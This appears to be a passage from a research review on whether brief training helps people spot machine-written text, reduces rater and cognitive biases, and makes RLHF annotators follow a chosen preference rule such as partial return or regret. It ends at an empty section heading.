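The researchers collected 50 human texts in each of three domains: stories from Reddit, local news articles and recipes. They had GPT-2 and its much larger successor, GPT-3, each write 50 more per domain. They recruited 780 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers as evaluators. Each evaluator read five passages of a little over 100 words from a single domain, and any machine texts came from a single model. Evaluators rated each passage as definitely human, possibly human, possibly machine or definitely machine, and explained their answer. Human and machine texts were equally likely, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

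Evaluators were right 57.9% of the time when the machine texts came from GPT-2 and 49.9% when they came from GPT-3. With GPT-3, they did no better than chance in any domain, and they answered "human" about 65% of the time.

The researchers sorted the reasons evaluators gave in 150 of the GPT-3 explanations. About 47% concerned form, such as grammar, spelling and style, 25% concerned content, and 28% concerned what machines can or cannot do. Evaluators often drew opposite conclusions from the same feature. One evaluator took a missing Oxford comma as proof of a human author, reasoning that a computer would have included it. Another saw "human uncertainty" in a recipe that said to marinate apples for "about 30 minutes". *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) lists hedging among the cues people use for this task but notes that it is not consistently reliable.

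### Three kinds of brief training

Clark and colleagues then repeated the GPT-3 task with 1,170 new workers, who first went through one of three kinds of training.

The first was a set of written instructions to look for repetition and for inaccurate or contradictory statements, with a warning that grammar, spelling and style could be misleading. Evaluators didn't have to do any extra work, so these instructions were the easiest training to ignore.

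The second gave evaluators three practice texts from their domain. After each guess, they saw the correct answer and a short explanation. For one machine-written story, the explanation was that the text was repetitive and went nowhere.

The third training method used the same three texts and explanations, but paired each text with one from the other source, human or machine, that had the same kind of opening. Evaluators had to pick the machine-written text in each pair. Because this required more reading, the researchers paid $2.25, compared with $1.75 for the practice examples and $1.25 for the instructions.

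The table gives the share of correct answers, with the share of "human" answers in brackets.

| Training | Stories | News | Recipes | All domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% (62%) | 51% (66%) | 50% (66%) | 50% (65%) |
| Written instructions | 50% (58%) | 56% (63%) | 50% (68%) | 52% (63%) |
| Practice examples | 57% (54%) | 53% (58%) | 56% (55%) | 55% (56%) |
| Paired comparisons | 56% (48%) | 52% (54%) | 51% (54%) | 53% (52%) |

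Practice examples were the only training that produced a statistically significant gain over no training (p < 0.003 after correction for multiple comparisons), and they did so only when the researchers pooled the three domains. The gains from examples were 8.6 points for stories, 6.2 for recipes and 1.9 for news, but none was significant alone. With 130 evaluators per group and five answers each, a gain in one domain needed to be roughly nine points to pass the paper's significance threshold. The experiment therefore cannot establish that examples help with stories but not with news.

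The fall in "human" answers raises the question of a criterion shift. If we assume that exactly half of the texts were human, we can estimate the hit and false-alarm rates from the paper's averages:

| Training | Machine texts called "machine" | Human texts called "machine" | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 35% | 0.0 | 0.37 |
| Written instructions | 39% | 35% | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| Practice examples | 50% | 39% | 0.3 | 0.14 |
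| Paired comparisons | 50% | 45% | 0.1 | 0.06 |

Someone who cannot tell the two kinds of text apart will score 50% on a balanced test however often they answer "machine". The rise to 55% therefore reflects better discrimination, though a d′ of 0.3 is still very low. Paired comparisons mostly made evaluators more inclined to answer "machine". These evaluators caught as many machine texts as those who had practised with examples, but wrongly flagged more human texts. Counting only the machine texts caught would have made the two methods look equally good.

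Practice with examples also made evaluators more confident. The share of "definitely" answers rose from about 50% to 65%, while accuracy rose by only five points. This could be a problem for a developer who gives more weight to confident labels.

Training changed the evaluators' reasons more than their accuracy. In 150 explanations from evaluators who had practised with examples, content accounted for 50% of the reasons, double the earlier share. Form fell to 33% and beliefs about machines to 18%. The training had shifted their attention towards content, as the researchers wanted, but most still couldn't tell whether a human or a machine had written the text.

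### Why so little improvement?

A weak cue helps little, even if an evaluator learns it perfectly. Suppose that 30% of machine texts and 20% of human texts are noticeably repetitive. Given equal numbers of each, an evaluator who labels only the repetitive texts as machine-written will be right 55% of the time. Clark and colleagues chose their cues from earlier research and a pilot with 33 people, in which the most accurate evaluators tended to mention repetition. Factual errors may be a better cue, but few readers can check a story from another state's local newspaper. One evaluator thought an article seemed machine-written because it listed many facts.

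Practice was also very short, and evaluators' pay did not depend on accuracy. Three texts can hardly cover the range of what a model writes, and evaluators might learn something that applies only to those texts.

Many evaluators labelled GPT-3 texts as human because they believed machines could not write fluently or describe emotions. Clark and colleagues suggest that training should instead correct this belief. Such training would come closer to debiasing than a list of cues does, but they did not test it.

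### Longer practice and feedback

In *Real or Fake Text?* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022), university students played a game in which a passage began with human writing and usually switched to machine text. They saw one sentence at a time and tried to spot the switch, then learned the answer. A correct guess earned five points, a late one earned fewer, and an early one earned none.

One group received course credit for playing for 30 minutes, whatever they scored. A second group received credit in proportion to their score and also got a detailed guide to the errors that language models make. The second group's scores rose with practice (a correlation of 0.42 between rounds played and score), while the first group's did not (−0.06). The second group averaged 2.13 points per round and the first group 1.97, compared with 1.31 for guessing.

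These results fit the idea that people need practice, guidance and a reason to try. But the groups came from different sections of the course, and the second group played about three times as many rounds per person, so the study cannot isolate the effect of the guide or the incentive. The incentive also led some students to earn points without effort by always choosing the end of the passage. Dugan and colleagues removed runs of five or more identical guesses, which affected 61 of the 241 players.

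Milička, Marklová and colleagues tested the effect of feedback alone in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025). They showed 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of short texts, with one text in each pair written by a person and the other by GPT-4o, and asked which was human. They randomly assigned participants to see the correct answer after every pair or to see their results only at the end. Neither group received a list of cues or an explanation.

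Participants who received immediate feedback were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those without it. Because everyone had to choose one text from each pair, a general tendency to answer "human" could not affect the score. The odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each trial in the feedback group and did not rise measurably in the other group. Feedback also made confidence a better indicator of accuracy. Without it, participants who gave the highest confidence rating were right less than half the time.

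The study by Milička and colleagues comes closest to showing that training can correct a bias. Participants found the machine text easier to read in about 70% of pairs, yet they tended to assume that the more readable text was human. Without feedback, the odds of a correct answer were about eight times as high when participants found the human text more readable. With feedback, the ratio fell to 3.4, so they still relied on the misleading cue, but much less. However, the researchers measured accuracy while participants were still receiving feedback and used texts from only one model, so they did not test whether the improvement lasts or carries over to other models.

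More practice may eventually reduce accuracy. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) report that accuracy on news texts rose over the first 15 to 20 items and fell after about 30, a decline they attribute to fatigue. The evidence for this pattern is weak. About 98% of the texts were machine-written, so accuracy could have changed just because people answered "machine" more or less often, not because their skill changed. The paper's totals are also inconsistent. It reports 2,318 judgements, but 1,054 participants judging at least five texts each would have made over 5,000.

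### Trained people or selected people?

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, report much higher accuracy. Five frequent users read 300 English articles, half of them written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1-Pro. Their majority vote was wrong on one article. On the first 60, they individually caught 93% of the machine texts and wrongly flagged about 3% of the human ones. Four annotators who did not use language models for writing caught 57% and wrongly flagged about 52%.

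The researchers gave no training or feedback, so the study does not test either. It also offers only limited support for the value of experience, because the researchers chose the five annotators for their accuracy. One had excelled in a pilot. To find more, the researchers recruited ten people who frequently used language models and had a background in writing or editing. Only five of the ten got at least four out of five difficult articles right, and four of those five reached 90% on the full set of 60.

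Most of the experienced recruits therefore failed to qualify. Those who passed were skilled, since they also did well on the 240 articles not used to select them. But they might have gained that skill by editing machine text, or they might already have been unusually careful readers. Milička and colleagues found no link between how often people used AI and how well they detected its text, although they did not ask participants specifically about editing it.

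The same problem affects an older comparison. *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (2019) reports that crowdworkers cast over 70% of their "definitely" votes for "human", although half the texts were machine-written. A second group, the "expert raters", cast 52% for "human" and exceeded 70% accuracy on the longest texts. Clark and colleagues describe these raters as trained, but they were also different people from the crowdworkers.

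Developers may find it more practical to select skilled annotators than to train unskilled ones. The answers to an entry test for this task are facts about who wrote each text, so unlike the tests that preference-labelling projects use, it cannot favour candidates who share the researchers' taste.

Even carefully selected annotators can rely on cues that go out of date. One of the five caught every machine text by Claude but only 17% of those by o1-Pro. This annotator took contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and o1-Pro used both. When the researchers prompted o1-Pro to avoid the usual signs of machine writing, the same annotator caught none. The majority vote stayed accurate because the other annotators looked at different things, such as whether quotations sounded natural or whether the article flowed. Russell and colleagues suggest that training could teach each annotator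 the cues the others use. But if everyone learned the same list, one new model could fool them all.

### What this says about a bias against hedges

People who try to detect machine text usually want to find the right answer but don't know how. Practice at finding errors may not help an annotator much if they reject hedged answers because they dislike hesitation.

The study by Clark and colleagues also supports the proposal less than the citation might suggest. Two of its three training methods produced no significant gain, and the third left evaluators close to chance. None of the detection studies tested whether training improved preference labels, or whether people who got better at spotting machine text also got better at judging its quality.

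The shift from form to content is still relevant, because the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study seemed to judge accuracy by tone. The feedback result is more encouraging, and a developer could apply it by showing annotators pairs of answers about capital cities and revealing the correct one after each choice. Someone who rejected "I think it's Nouakchott" would learn immediately that the hedged answer was right. If hedged and direct answers were correct equally often, annotators would gain nothing by favouring either style.

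The detection studies do not test whether a habit learned on questions about capital cities would carry over to questions without an answer key, such as whether to leave a job.

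## What workplace rater training and general debiasing courses show

A manager who rates an employee's communication skills has no answer key, like an annotator who compares two pieces of career advice. Psychologists have tested ways to train such raters since the 1970s. They found early on that training can remove a recognised bias from ratings without making them more accurate.

### Training people to avoid rating errors

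The older method, rater error training, describes common mistakes and tells raters to avoid them. Two examples are leniency, which means giving nearly everyone high marks, and halo, which means letting one trait influence all the ratings. For instance, a manager who admires an employee's planning may also rate them higher for communication. The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study did something similar when they rated irrelevant texts as less factual.

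Pulakos (1983), in *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, randomly assigned 108 people to error training, accuracy training, both or neither, and had them rate people on videotape. Error training reduced halo but had no effect on leniency or accuracy. Accuracy training made the ratings more accurate and less lenient. People who received both kinds were less accurate than those who received accuracy training alone, perhaps because worrying about the pattern of their ratings distracted them from the performance they were rating. *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats* summarizes several earlier experiments with similar results, in which rater training reduced common errors but error training had "virtually no effect on rating accuracy".

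Ratings can show less apparent error without being more accurate, because researchers often infer error from the pattern of the ratings. For example, consistently similar marks for an employee's planning and communication can look like halo error, but a conscientious person may really be good at both.

In this invented example, a manager rates four employees from 1 to 7 on planning and communication. The manager always rates planning accurately, so only the communication ratings change.

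| | Planning | Communication: true score | Before training | After error training | After learning a standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Ben | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Carla | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Dev | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Average error | | | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Correlation with planning | | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.87 |

At first the manager repeats each planning score as the communication score, which is a real halo effect. After a warning that people have both strengths and weaknesses, the manager marks Asha down and Dev up. The correlation between the two scores falls from 1.00 to 0.45, and a study that measured only halo would report a success. But the true correlation is 0.89, and the average error has tripled. In the last column, the manager has learned what good communication looks like, and the error is half that of the first ratings, although the correlation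 is only slightly lower. Measuring leniency has the same problem, because high marks are correct if the team is good.

Annotators who rate hedged answers as less accurate could also be showing a halo effect, or they could be right. In the exam answers that Zhou and colleagues collected, hedged answers were correct less often than confident ones. Training that removed every link between hedging and rated accuracy would make ratings of such answers less accurate.

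### Teaching a shared standard

*Beyond rating accuracy* (2024) traces the main alternative, frame-of-reference training, to a 1981 proposal by Bernardin and Buckley, who wanted something better than error training because its results were inconsistent. Raters learn what each dimension covers and what kind of behaviour deserves a low, middling or high mark. They then practise rating examples and learn the correct rating for each one and the reasons for it. Although little of the training is about bias, it gives raters a standard to compare each performance with, so they depend less on a general impression.

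*Understanding Frame-of-Reference Training* (Woehr, 1994) proposed that the shared standard of good performance raters learn in this training also guides what they remember. In the paper's experiment, raters who had the training rated individual employees more accurately.

*Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) pooled the research on four kinds of rater training. It treated halo, leniency, rating accuracy and observation accuracy as separate outcomes, so a fall in halo would not be mistaken for a gain in accuracy. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) updated that analysis with over four times as many studies and concluded that frame-of-reference training is effective at improving accuracy.

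Frame-of-reference training does not show a benefit in every setting. Maniar's *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity of surgical skill assessments* reports a trial that randomly assigned 47 surgeons to this training or none, then had them rate trainees' stitching and knot tying. The training had no significant effect on how the assessment tools performed. With so few raters, the trial could have missed a modest benefit, or the surgeons may already have shared a standard.

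In this research, "accuracy" usually means agreement with experts who have studied the same performance closely, because nobody can look up an employee's true communication score. Frame-of-reference training teaches raters the experts' standard, and researchers then measure how closely the raters follow it. Trainees who pick up the experts' mistakes will therefore score as more accurate, much as candidates who share the researchers' bias will score higher on a developer's entry test.

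### A game and a video against six biases

Rater training prepares people for one task, whereas general debiasing courses are meant to improve judgement across many tasks. In *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues tested whether a single session could do this. An American intelligence research agency funded the work and chose six biases that affect intelligence analysts.

The first experiment covered three of them:

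- confirmation bias, the habit of seeking and interpreting evidence so that it supports what one already thinks
- the fundamental attribution error, which means explaining behaviour by personality when circumstances are responsible
- the bias blind spot, which means seeing oneself as less biased than one's peers

The second covered anchoring on an initial figure, judging probability by resemblance to a typical case (representativeness), and assuming that other people think and feel as one does. Psychologists call this last bias "social projection", a confusing term here because the bias is the error annotators make when they try to predict other people's labels.

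The researchers randomly assigned participants to watch a 30-minute video or play a computer game that took about an hour. The video explained each bias, acted out examples and suggested remedies. In the first game, players searched for a missing neighbour and made decisions that tended to bring out the biases. After each of the three levels, experts explained the biases, and players learned how biased their decisions had been. They then did practice problems with immediate feedback.

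Participants took bias tests before the session, immediately after it, and again eight weeks later in the first experiment or twelve weeks later in the second. The table shows how far the average bias score fell from its pre-session level.

| | Game: straight after | Game: at follow-up | Video: straight after | Video: at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 46% | 35% | 19% | 20% |
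| Second experiment | 32% | 24% | 26% | 19% |

The game also reduced forms of confirmation bias that it had not taught, and this reduction was still present after eight weeks.

Another test measured whether participants could recognise the biases and tell them apart. In the first experiment, both groups scored about 35 out of 100 before the session. Straight after it, the video group scored 69 and the game group 59, even though the video group still committed more of the biases. A developer would therefore learn little about annotators' labels by testing whether they can define a bias after a briefing.

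The experiments had no untrained group, so some of the improvement could have come from taking similar tests repeatedly. The game lasted twice as long as the video, so the difference in their effects may not be due to feedback alone. About 30% of the people recruited did not complete the follow-up. The anchoring test was so unreliable that Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021) dismiss its results as meaningless in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*.

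A later study by Rhodes and co-authors, summarised by Korteling and colleagues, addressed the first problem. It compared five debiasing games, including the one about the missing neighbour, with a video about the same biases and an unrelated video. People who saw the unrelated video were less biased eight weeks later, so retesting accounts for some of the gain. The games reduced bias more than the unrelated video did, but their advantage over the relevant video was inconsistent. Four of the five games beat it after eight weeks in the first experiment, but none of the three games tested in the second did so after twelve.

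### One decision outside the laboratory

People who have just had a lesson on bias know what a test of bias measures. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tried to avoid this problem with graduate business students in Paris. The students signed up to play the missing-neighbour game, which their school offered as free training in managerial decisions. They also solved a business case in an ordinary class, with different staff and no sign that the case was connected to the game. Some happened to play the game before the case and some after it.

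The case was based on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. Each student played the leader of a motor-racing team and had to decide whether to race on a cold day or withdraw and take a guaranteed loss. One graph showed the temperatures at which the engine had failed, and another showed the temperatures of races without a failure. Students had to compare the two graphs to see that the engine was almost certain to fail in the cold.

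Of the 108 untrained students, 72.2% wrongly chose to race. Of the 182 trained students, 58.8% still did, a fall of 13.4 percentage points, or 19% in relative terms. The article originally gave the relative fall as 29%, but the abstract now on the journal's site gives 19%.

The students picked their own sessions, so better decision makers might have signed up earlier. Trained students did score higher on a short test of reflective thinking, although the game itself could have caused that. The effect remained when Sellier and colleagues adjusted for grades, reflective thinking and other characteristics. It also remained among students who played the game within a few days before or after the case, who should have been more alike. Among those who played within one day of the case, 50% of trained students chose to race, compared with 85.7% of untrained students. But the reported statistics imply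 that this last comparison included only 14 untrained students, two of whom chose not to race.

The researchers also argue that the benefit lasted, because students who had trained six or seven weeks earlier did about as well as those who had trained within the previous 11 days. But 63.2% of the 57 students in the earlier group chose to race, nine points below the rate among the 108 untrained students. With groups of this size, that gap could easily be due to chance.

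It is less clear whether the students read the evidence better or only became more cautious. Withdrawing was the right answer, so anything that made them more willing to withdraw would have looked like better judgement. Trained students wrote fewer arguments for racing (1.45 on average, compared with 2.07) but not significantly more arguments against it. They also gave temperature no more attention in their written answers, although it was the key to the case.

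Sellier and colleagues considered whether training had made students more cautious in general. Trained students were less confident in their decisions, but the effect of training remained, just within the usual limit for significance, when the analysis accounted for confidence. That makes general caution less likely but doesn't rule it out, since a person can be confident in a cautious decision. A second case in which the data favoured racing would have been a better check. In PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making*, the three researchers respond to the worry that training might make people overcorrect by pointing out that trained students chose the better option more often. But the only case favoured not racing, so that result can't distinguish better judgement from overcorrection. The researchers acknowledge that this was a single field experiment and needs replication.

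### What the wider research adds

Korteling and colleagues searched for studies that measured bias at least two weeks after training or tested whether the benefit carried over to realistic situations. They found 12, and only the racing study met their standard for testing whether the benefit carried over. They concluded that there was too little evidence that such training substantially improves real decisions. Their argument is partly mistaken, because they treat the 19% as the share of students who benefited, when it is the relative fall in wrong answers.

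Their other, stronger objection is that students may have learned a trick for problems that look like hypothesis tests without changing their general habits of thought. Confirmation bias affects what people look for, notice and remember, but the game taught only one remedy, testing a belief by looking for evidence against it.

One of the 12 studies, *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?* (Aczel, Bago and colleagues, 2015), compared two kinds of training with 154 participants. One explained the biases and suggested remedies, and the other used analogies to have people practise recognising the same underlying problem in different situations. After four weeks, only the analogy training had produced a lasting improvement, and only on a combined score for four statistical errors, such as ignoring sample size. Neither kind of training had a significant lasting effect on any single bias.

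A larger analysis, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025), found a small average benefit. It identified 54 randomised trials with students. In the 41 that the reviewers could pool, training reduced biased answers by 0.26 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39), so an average trained student would do better than about 60% of untrained ones. But every trial had an unclear or high risk of methodological bias, and the reviewers leave open whether the benefit extends beyond the classroom.

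Much longer training may achieve more. Bishop et al. (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Debias Reasoning*, compared students who had a semester of training in rules of reasoning with students in philosophy classes without it. The trained students were less biased on every rule except the one against the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of heads makes tails more likely. The differences on the other rules exceeded 0.8 standard deviations for up to 16 months. The course taught students each rule and then had them practise spotting situations where they might fail to apply it, which is much more than a developer's briefing usually includes.

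### The bias blind spot

Telling annotators that people tend to mark down hedged answers relies on them looking for the habit in their own choices. The bias blind spot is a reason to doubt that they will. An annotator can accept that other people prefer a confident tone, still believe they rejected a hedged answer because it was vague, and so apply the reminder only to others.

Training can reduce the blind spot, at least as questionnaires measure it. Morewedge and colleagues found that the game reduced it more than the video did, both immediately and after eight weeks. In the racing study, trained students scored half a standard deviation lower than untrained ones. Other results are mixed. Korteling and colleagues' review includes a study by Bessarabova and co-authors that found a different game reduced the blind spot over eight weeks, and one by Shaw and co-authors that found no reduction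 from either a game or a video.

The bias blind spot is the gap between how biased people think they are and how biased they think others are. People can narrow it by admitting to more bias or by thinking better of their peers, without changing how they judge, so even a clear reduction would not show that they had become less biased. A course that stresses how biased everyone is also makes it fairly obvious which answer the researchers want.

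The game asked players to estimate how biased they had been and then showed them their results, so they did not have to discover their biases by introspection. A developer could do something similar with pairs of answers that make the same claim, one hedged and one direct. An annotator who learns that they chose the direct version in 17 of 20 pairs can no longer assume that only other people are biased. Whether 17 is too many depends on how often the hedges were justified.

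Some evidence favours appeals to self-awareness. *Drawing Participants Attention to Their Own Biases Reduces Formation of False Memories* (2025) reports an experiment with 1,026 Democrats and Republicans in the United States. Participants whose attention was drawn to their own biases later reported fewer false memories of political news, especially of stories that suited their side. The effect was somewhat stronger among people who experienced their own bias during the exercise, but it also appeared among those who did not. However, remembering an invented story is a different error from disliking a hedged answer, and the result shows better memory only if people still recognise the true stories.

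### From appraisals to preference labels

Halo is a real risk in preference labelling, but leniency matters much less when annotators compare two answers, because an annotator who is equally generous to both still has to choose one. Leniency would matter more if the developer asked for separate scores out of ten.

Annotators' training also doesn't have to transfer as far as business students' training does, because annotators make the same kind of judgement hundreds of times, often with the training material at hand. If they learn only a narrow trick, as Korteling and colleagues suspect the game's players did, that may be enough, provided it is a good one. For example, "check the claim before you consider the tone" would help with most factual questions, while "don't penalise hedges" would help only when the hedge is justified.

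The results from rater training favour the first sort of instruction. They also suggest that adding a warning about bias to good guidelines could do some harm, since Pulakos found that error training made accuracy training less effective. That finding comes from one experiment in which 108 people rated videotapes, so it is a reason to test the combination rather than rule it out.

Developers' onboarding already has the form that frame-of-reference training needs. The reference standard is the hardest part to transfer, because the training requires examples whose proper ratings are already known. For questions about capital cities, a developer can prepare such examples using an atlas and the model's repeated answers. The trainer can then explain why "I think it's Nouakchott" deserves a high mark in one example and a lower one in another.

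For advice on whether to leave a job, people such as careers advisers would have to set the standard. They might agree on which reply is better and still share the annotators' preference for a confident tone.

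## Training and priming people who compare an agent's behaviour

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested whether researchers could change how people compare two stretches of driving in a simple game. Unlike career advice, the game has right answers, because its rules fix how many points each move is worth. An RLHF algorithm has to assume that annotators choose by some rule, and if the assumption is wrong, the algorithm misinterprets their labels. The researchers tried to get people to follow the assumed rule, rather than remove a bias or look for a rule that describes people better.

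Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, tried to change what annotators believe about the agent (the program whose actions they compare). The two studies share an author, W. Bradley Knox. Participants in both compared behaviour as RLHF annotators do, so these studies are more direct tests than the experiments on tweets, machine text or racing teams.

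### Two ways to score a stretch of driving

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how RLHF works for an agent that acts step by step. A person compares videos of short stretches of the agent's behaviour (trajectory segments), rather than replies, and says which they prefer. The algorithm uses these choices to learn a reward function, which assigns points to every possible move.

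The usual assumption is that people prefer the segment in which the agent collects more reward. This total is the segment's partial return:

$$\text{partial return}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{|\sigma|-1} r_t$$

Here σ is the segment, |σ| is the number of moves in it, and $r_t$ is the reward for move t. The name reflects that a segment usually covers only part of a journey.

Regret measures how far the agent departed from the best available decisions:

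$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{|\sigma|-1} \bigl(V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\bigr)$$

$V^*(s_t)$ is the highest total the agent could still collect from its position before move t. $Q^*(s_t, a_t)$ is the highest total it could collect by making the move it chose and then driving perfectly. A perfect move therefore has zero regret. When every move has a predictable result, the sum simplifies to the best total available at the start, minus both the points collected and the best total still available at the end.

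Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use the example of a vehicle to show how the two measures can disagree. The vehicle loses one point for every move, gains one for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal, where the journey ends. Suppose the vehicle starts five moves from the goal, and a coin lies three moves away in the opposite direction. One clip shows the vehicle driving to the coin, and the other shows it making three moves towards the goal.

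| | Drives to the coin | Drives towards the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 + 1 = −2 | −3 |
| Best total still available | 50 − 8 = 42 | 50 − 2 = 48 |
| Best possible final score | 40 | 45 |
| Regret (best score from the start is 45) | 5 | 0 |

Partial return favours the coin clip by one point, and regret favours the goal clip by five. Under the Bradley-Terry model's logistic formula, an annotator who follows partial return will choose the coin clip 73% of the time, and one who follows regret will choose the goal clip 99% of the time. If annotators choose the goal clip because it shows better driving, an algorithm that assumes they follow partial return will wrongly infer that the vehicle earns points just for moving towards the goal.

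Without training or priming, people seem to follow the regret rule more closely than the partial return rule. Knox et al. (2024), in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*, found that regret predicted real preferences better than partial return did and led to agents whose behaviour suited people better. But partial return is simpler to work with, and much existing research relies on it, so a developer might still prefer annotators who follow it.

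The distinction matters little for most chatbots today because, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues explain, developers usually treat a reply as a single decision, and the two rules then give the same result. It will matter more for AI agents that carry out long tasks. Suppose an agent booking a trip stops to check a date it is unsure about. An annotator who counts only what the agent has achieved so far will see a delay, while one who judges the decision may see the best possible move.

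### Showing, teaching and asking

In the full game, the vehicle moves around a small grid of streets. Reaching the destination earns 50 points, and hitting a sheep loses 50 and ends the journey. Each move loses one point on ordinary road and two on brick. Coins add a point, and roadblocks take one away. Participants learned these values and drove the vehicle themselves on practice maps. The learning algorithm received only their choices between clips, so the researchers could check both whether people followed a rule and whether the algorithm recovered a good reward function.

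Their simplest intervention was to show participants either the partial return or the regret of each of the two clips they were comparing, along with the figures used to calculate it. Nobody told them to use these numbers. A control group saw only the clips. This display could not work in a real project, because calculating the numbers requires the reward function that the developer is trying to learn. The researchers included it to find out whether people's choices would change at all.

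Training is more practical. Participants learned to calculate either the "score so far" (partial return) or the "biggest possible final score", which ranks two clips from the same starting point exactly as regret does. They practised on several clips and got feedback on their answers. They then compared six pairs without guidance, read the rule with a worked example, and compared six more, learning after each choice whether it was correct and why. Next they read a warning against the opposite mistake. People learning the regret rule, for instance, were told not to choose a path merely because it had the higher score so far. After six final practice pairs with feedback, each person compared 50 new pairs without feedback. The two trained groups and the control group had ten people each, and every group labelled the same 500 pairs.

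The researchers also tried rewording the question, without any training. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" They asked a second group which path had "better immediate outcomes", to encourage the partial-return rule, and a third group which path "reflects better decision-making", to encourage the regret rule. Each group had nine people.

The table shows how often people's choices matched each rule. It also shows whether the algorithm, assuming the same rule, learned a better reward function from their labels than from the control group's.

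| Intervention | Rule | Control group's choices that match | Influenced group's choices that match | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the statistic | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% | Better |
| | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% | Worse |
| | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% | Better |
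| | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | Better |
| Rewording the question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% | Better |
| | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | Better |

For the last column, the researchers divided each group's labels into training sets of various sizes and learned a reward function from each. They worked out the best way to drive under each reward function and scored it by the game's true points, scaled so that random driving gets 0 and perfect driving gets 1. They counted how often the score exceeded 0.9 and compared the groups by inspecting graphs, without a significance test.

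### How firm are the gains in conformity?

Displaying or teaching a rule clearly changed people's choices. Learning more about the game doesn't explain this by itself, because it should have made their choices fit both rules better. People who trained in partial return fitted the regret rule worse than the control group did.

The figures from the display experiment need more caution, because the groups compared different mixes of clips. The researchers had added pairs in which one clip ended early, often because the vehicle reached its destination. These made up about 46% of the pairs in the partial-return group and 41% in the regret group, but only 21% in the control group. If people find such pairs easy, the mix could account for part of the rise. The researchers also lost the data of the participants they excluded, so nobody can check how many they excluded.

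The training experiment avoided the first problem by giving every group the same pairs, but each group had only ten people. The significance tests compare hundreds of individual choices, and one person's choices tend to resemble each other. If we assume that people's match rates have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the gain of 21.8 points for partial return is nearly five standard errors. The gain of 6.6 points for regret is only one and a half standard errors, so it could plausibly be chance.

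Exclusions may also have made the groups less comparable. The researchers removed anyone who scored too low on a survey about the game or who ever preferred a clip that ended at a sheep to one that did not. This removed nine of the 19 people in each of the control and partial-return groups, but only one of 11 in the regret group. Participants took the survey after labelling the clips, so the regret training may have helped people pass. If the exclusions left the control group with unusually able players, the comparison would understate the effect of regret training.

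Participants who had learned partial return were asked which path had the highest "score so far", while the control group was asked which path they preferred, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the lessons from that of the question. The rewording experiment suggests that the question alone can matter, since asking about immediate outcomes raised the match with partial return by 10.4 points.

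In the regret group, people who followed the rule more often in the last six practice pairs did not follow it more often afterwards (a correlation of −0.14). This is very weak evidence against using the practice pairs as an entry test, because it comes from ten people. The researchers could not calculate a correlation for the partial-return group because everyone in it got the same practice score.

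### Following the rule did not guarantee a better reward

People trained to use partial return followed it much more closely than the control group did, but the algorithm learned a worse reward function from their labels. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the worse result mainly to the choice of clips.

Suppose the algorithm adds two points to the reward for every move. If two clips have three moves each, both gain six points, so the difference between their total rewards stays the same and the new reward function fits the labels just as well. But a move that used to be worth −1 point is now worth +1. An agent trained on this reward would score highest by driving around forever instead of reaching its destination.

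Comparisons between clips of different lengths can rule out this mistake. If one clip ends after two moves and the other after three, the extra points no longer cancel. In the training experiment, only 72 of the 500 pairs included a clip that ended early, because the researchers generated the clips from random moves to imitate a realistic project. Earlier work showed that partial return needs such pairs in this game, including some clips that end at the destination and others that end at a sheep.

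To test the explanation, the researchers added 50 pairs in which one clip reached the destination early. They labelled these automatically, using the partial-return rule and the true points. With the extra pairs, the algorithm learned good reward functions more often from every group's labels. This supports their explanation, although the added labels also had none of the errors that human labels would have had.

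Even when the algorithm assumed partial return, labels from people trained in regret produced good reward functions, and they worked better than labels that fit the assumption. The researchers suggest that this may be because an algorithm that assumes partial return can learn from regret-based choices how much worse each move is than the best one available. These values differ from the true points but are still a good guide to driving.

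Across the eight comparisons in the table, how closely annotators' choices matched a rule was a poor guide to the quality of the learned reward. In one comparison, the match with partial return rose by 22 points after training, but the reward got worse. In two others, the match with regret fell slightly, but the reward got better. A developer who measured only whether annotators had learned the rule would have misjudged all three. There were few enough annotators that chance may explain some of these results, but recruiting more would not have fixed the problem with clips of equal length.

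### Carrying the rule into a new game

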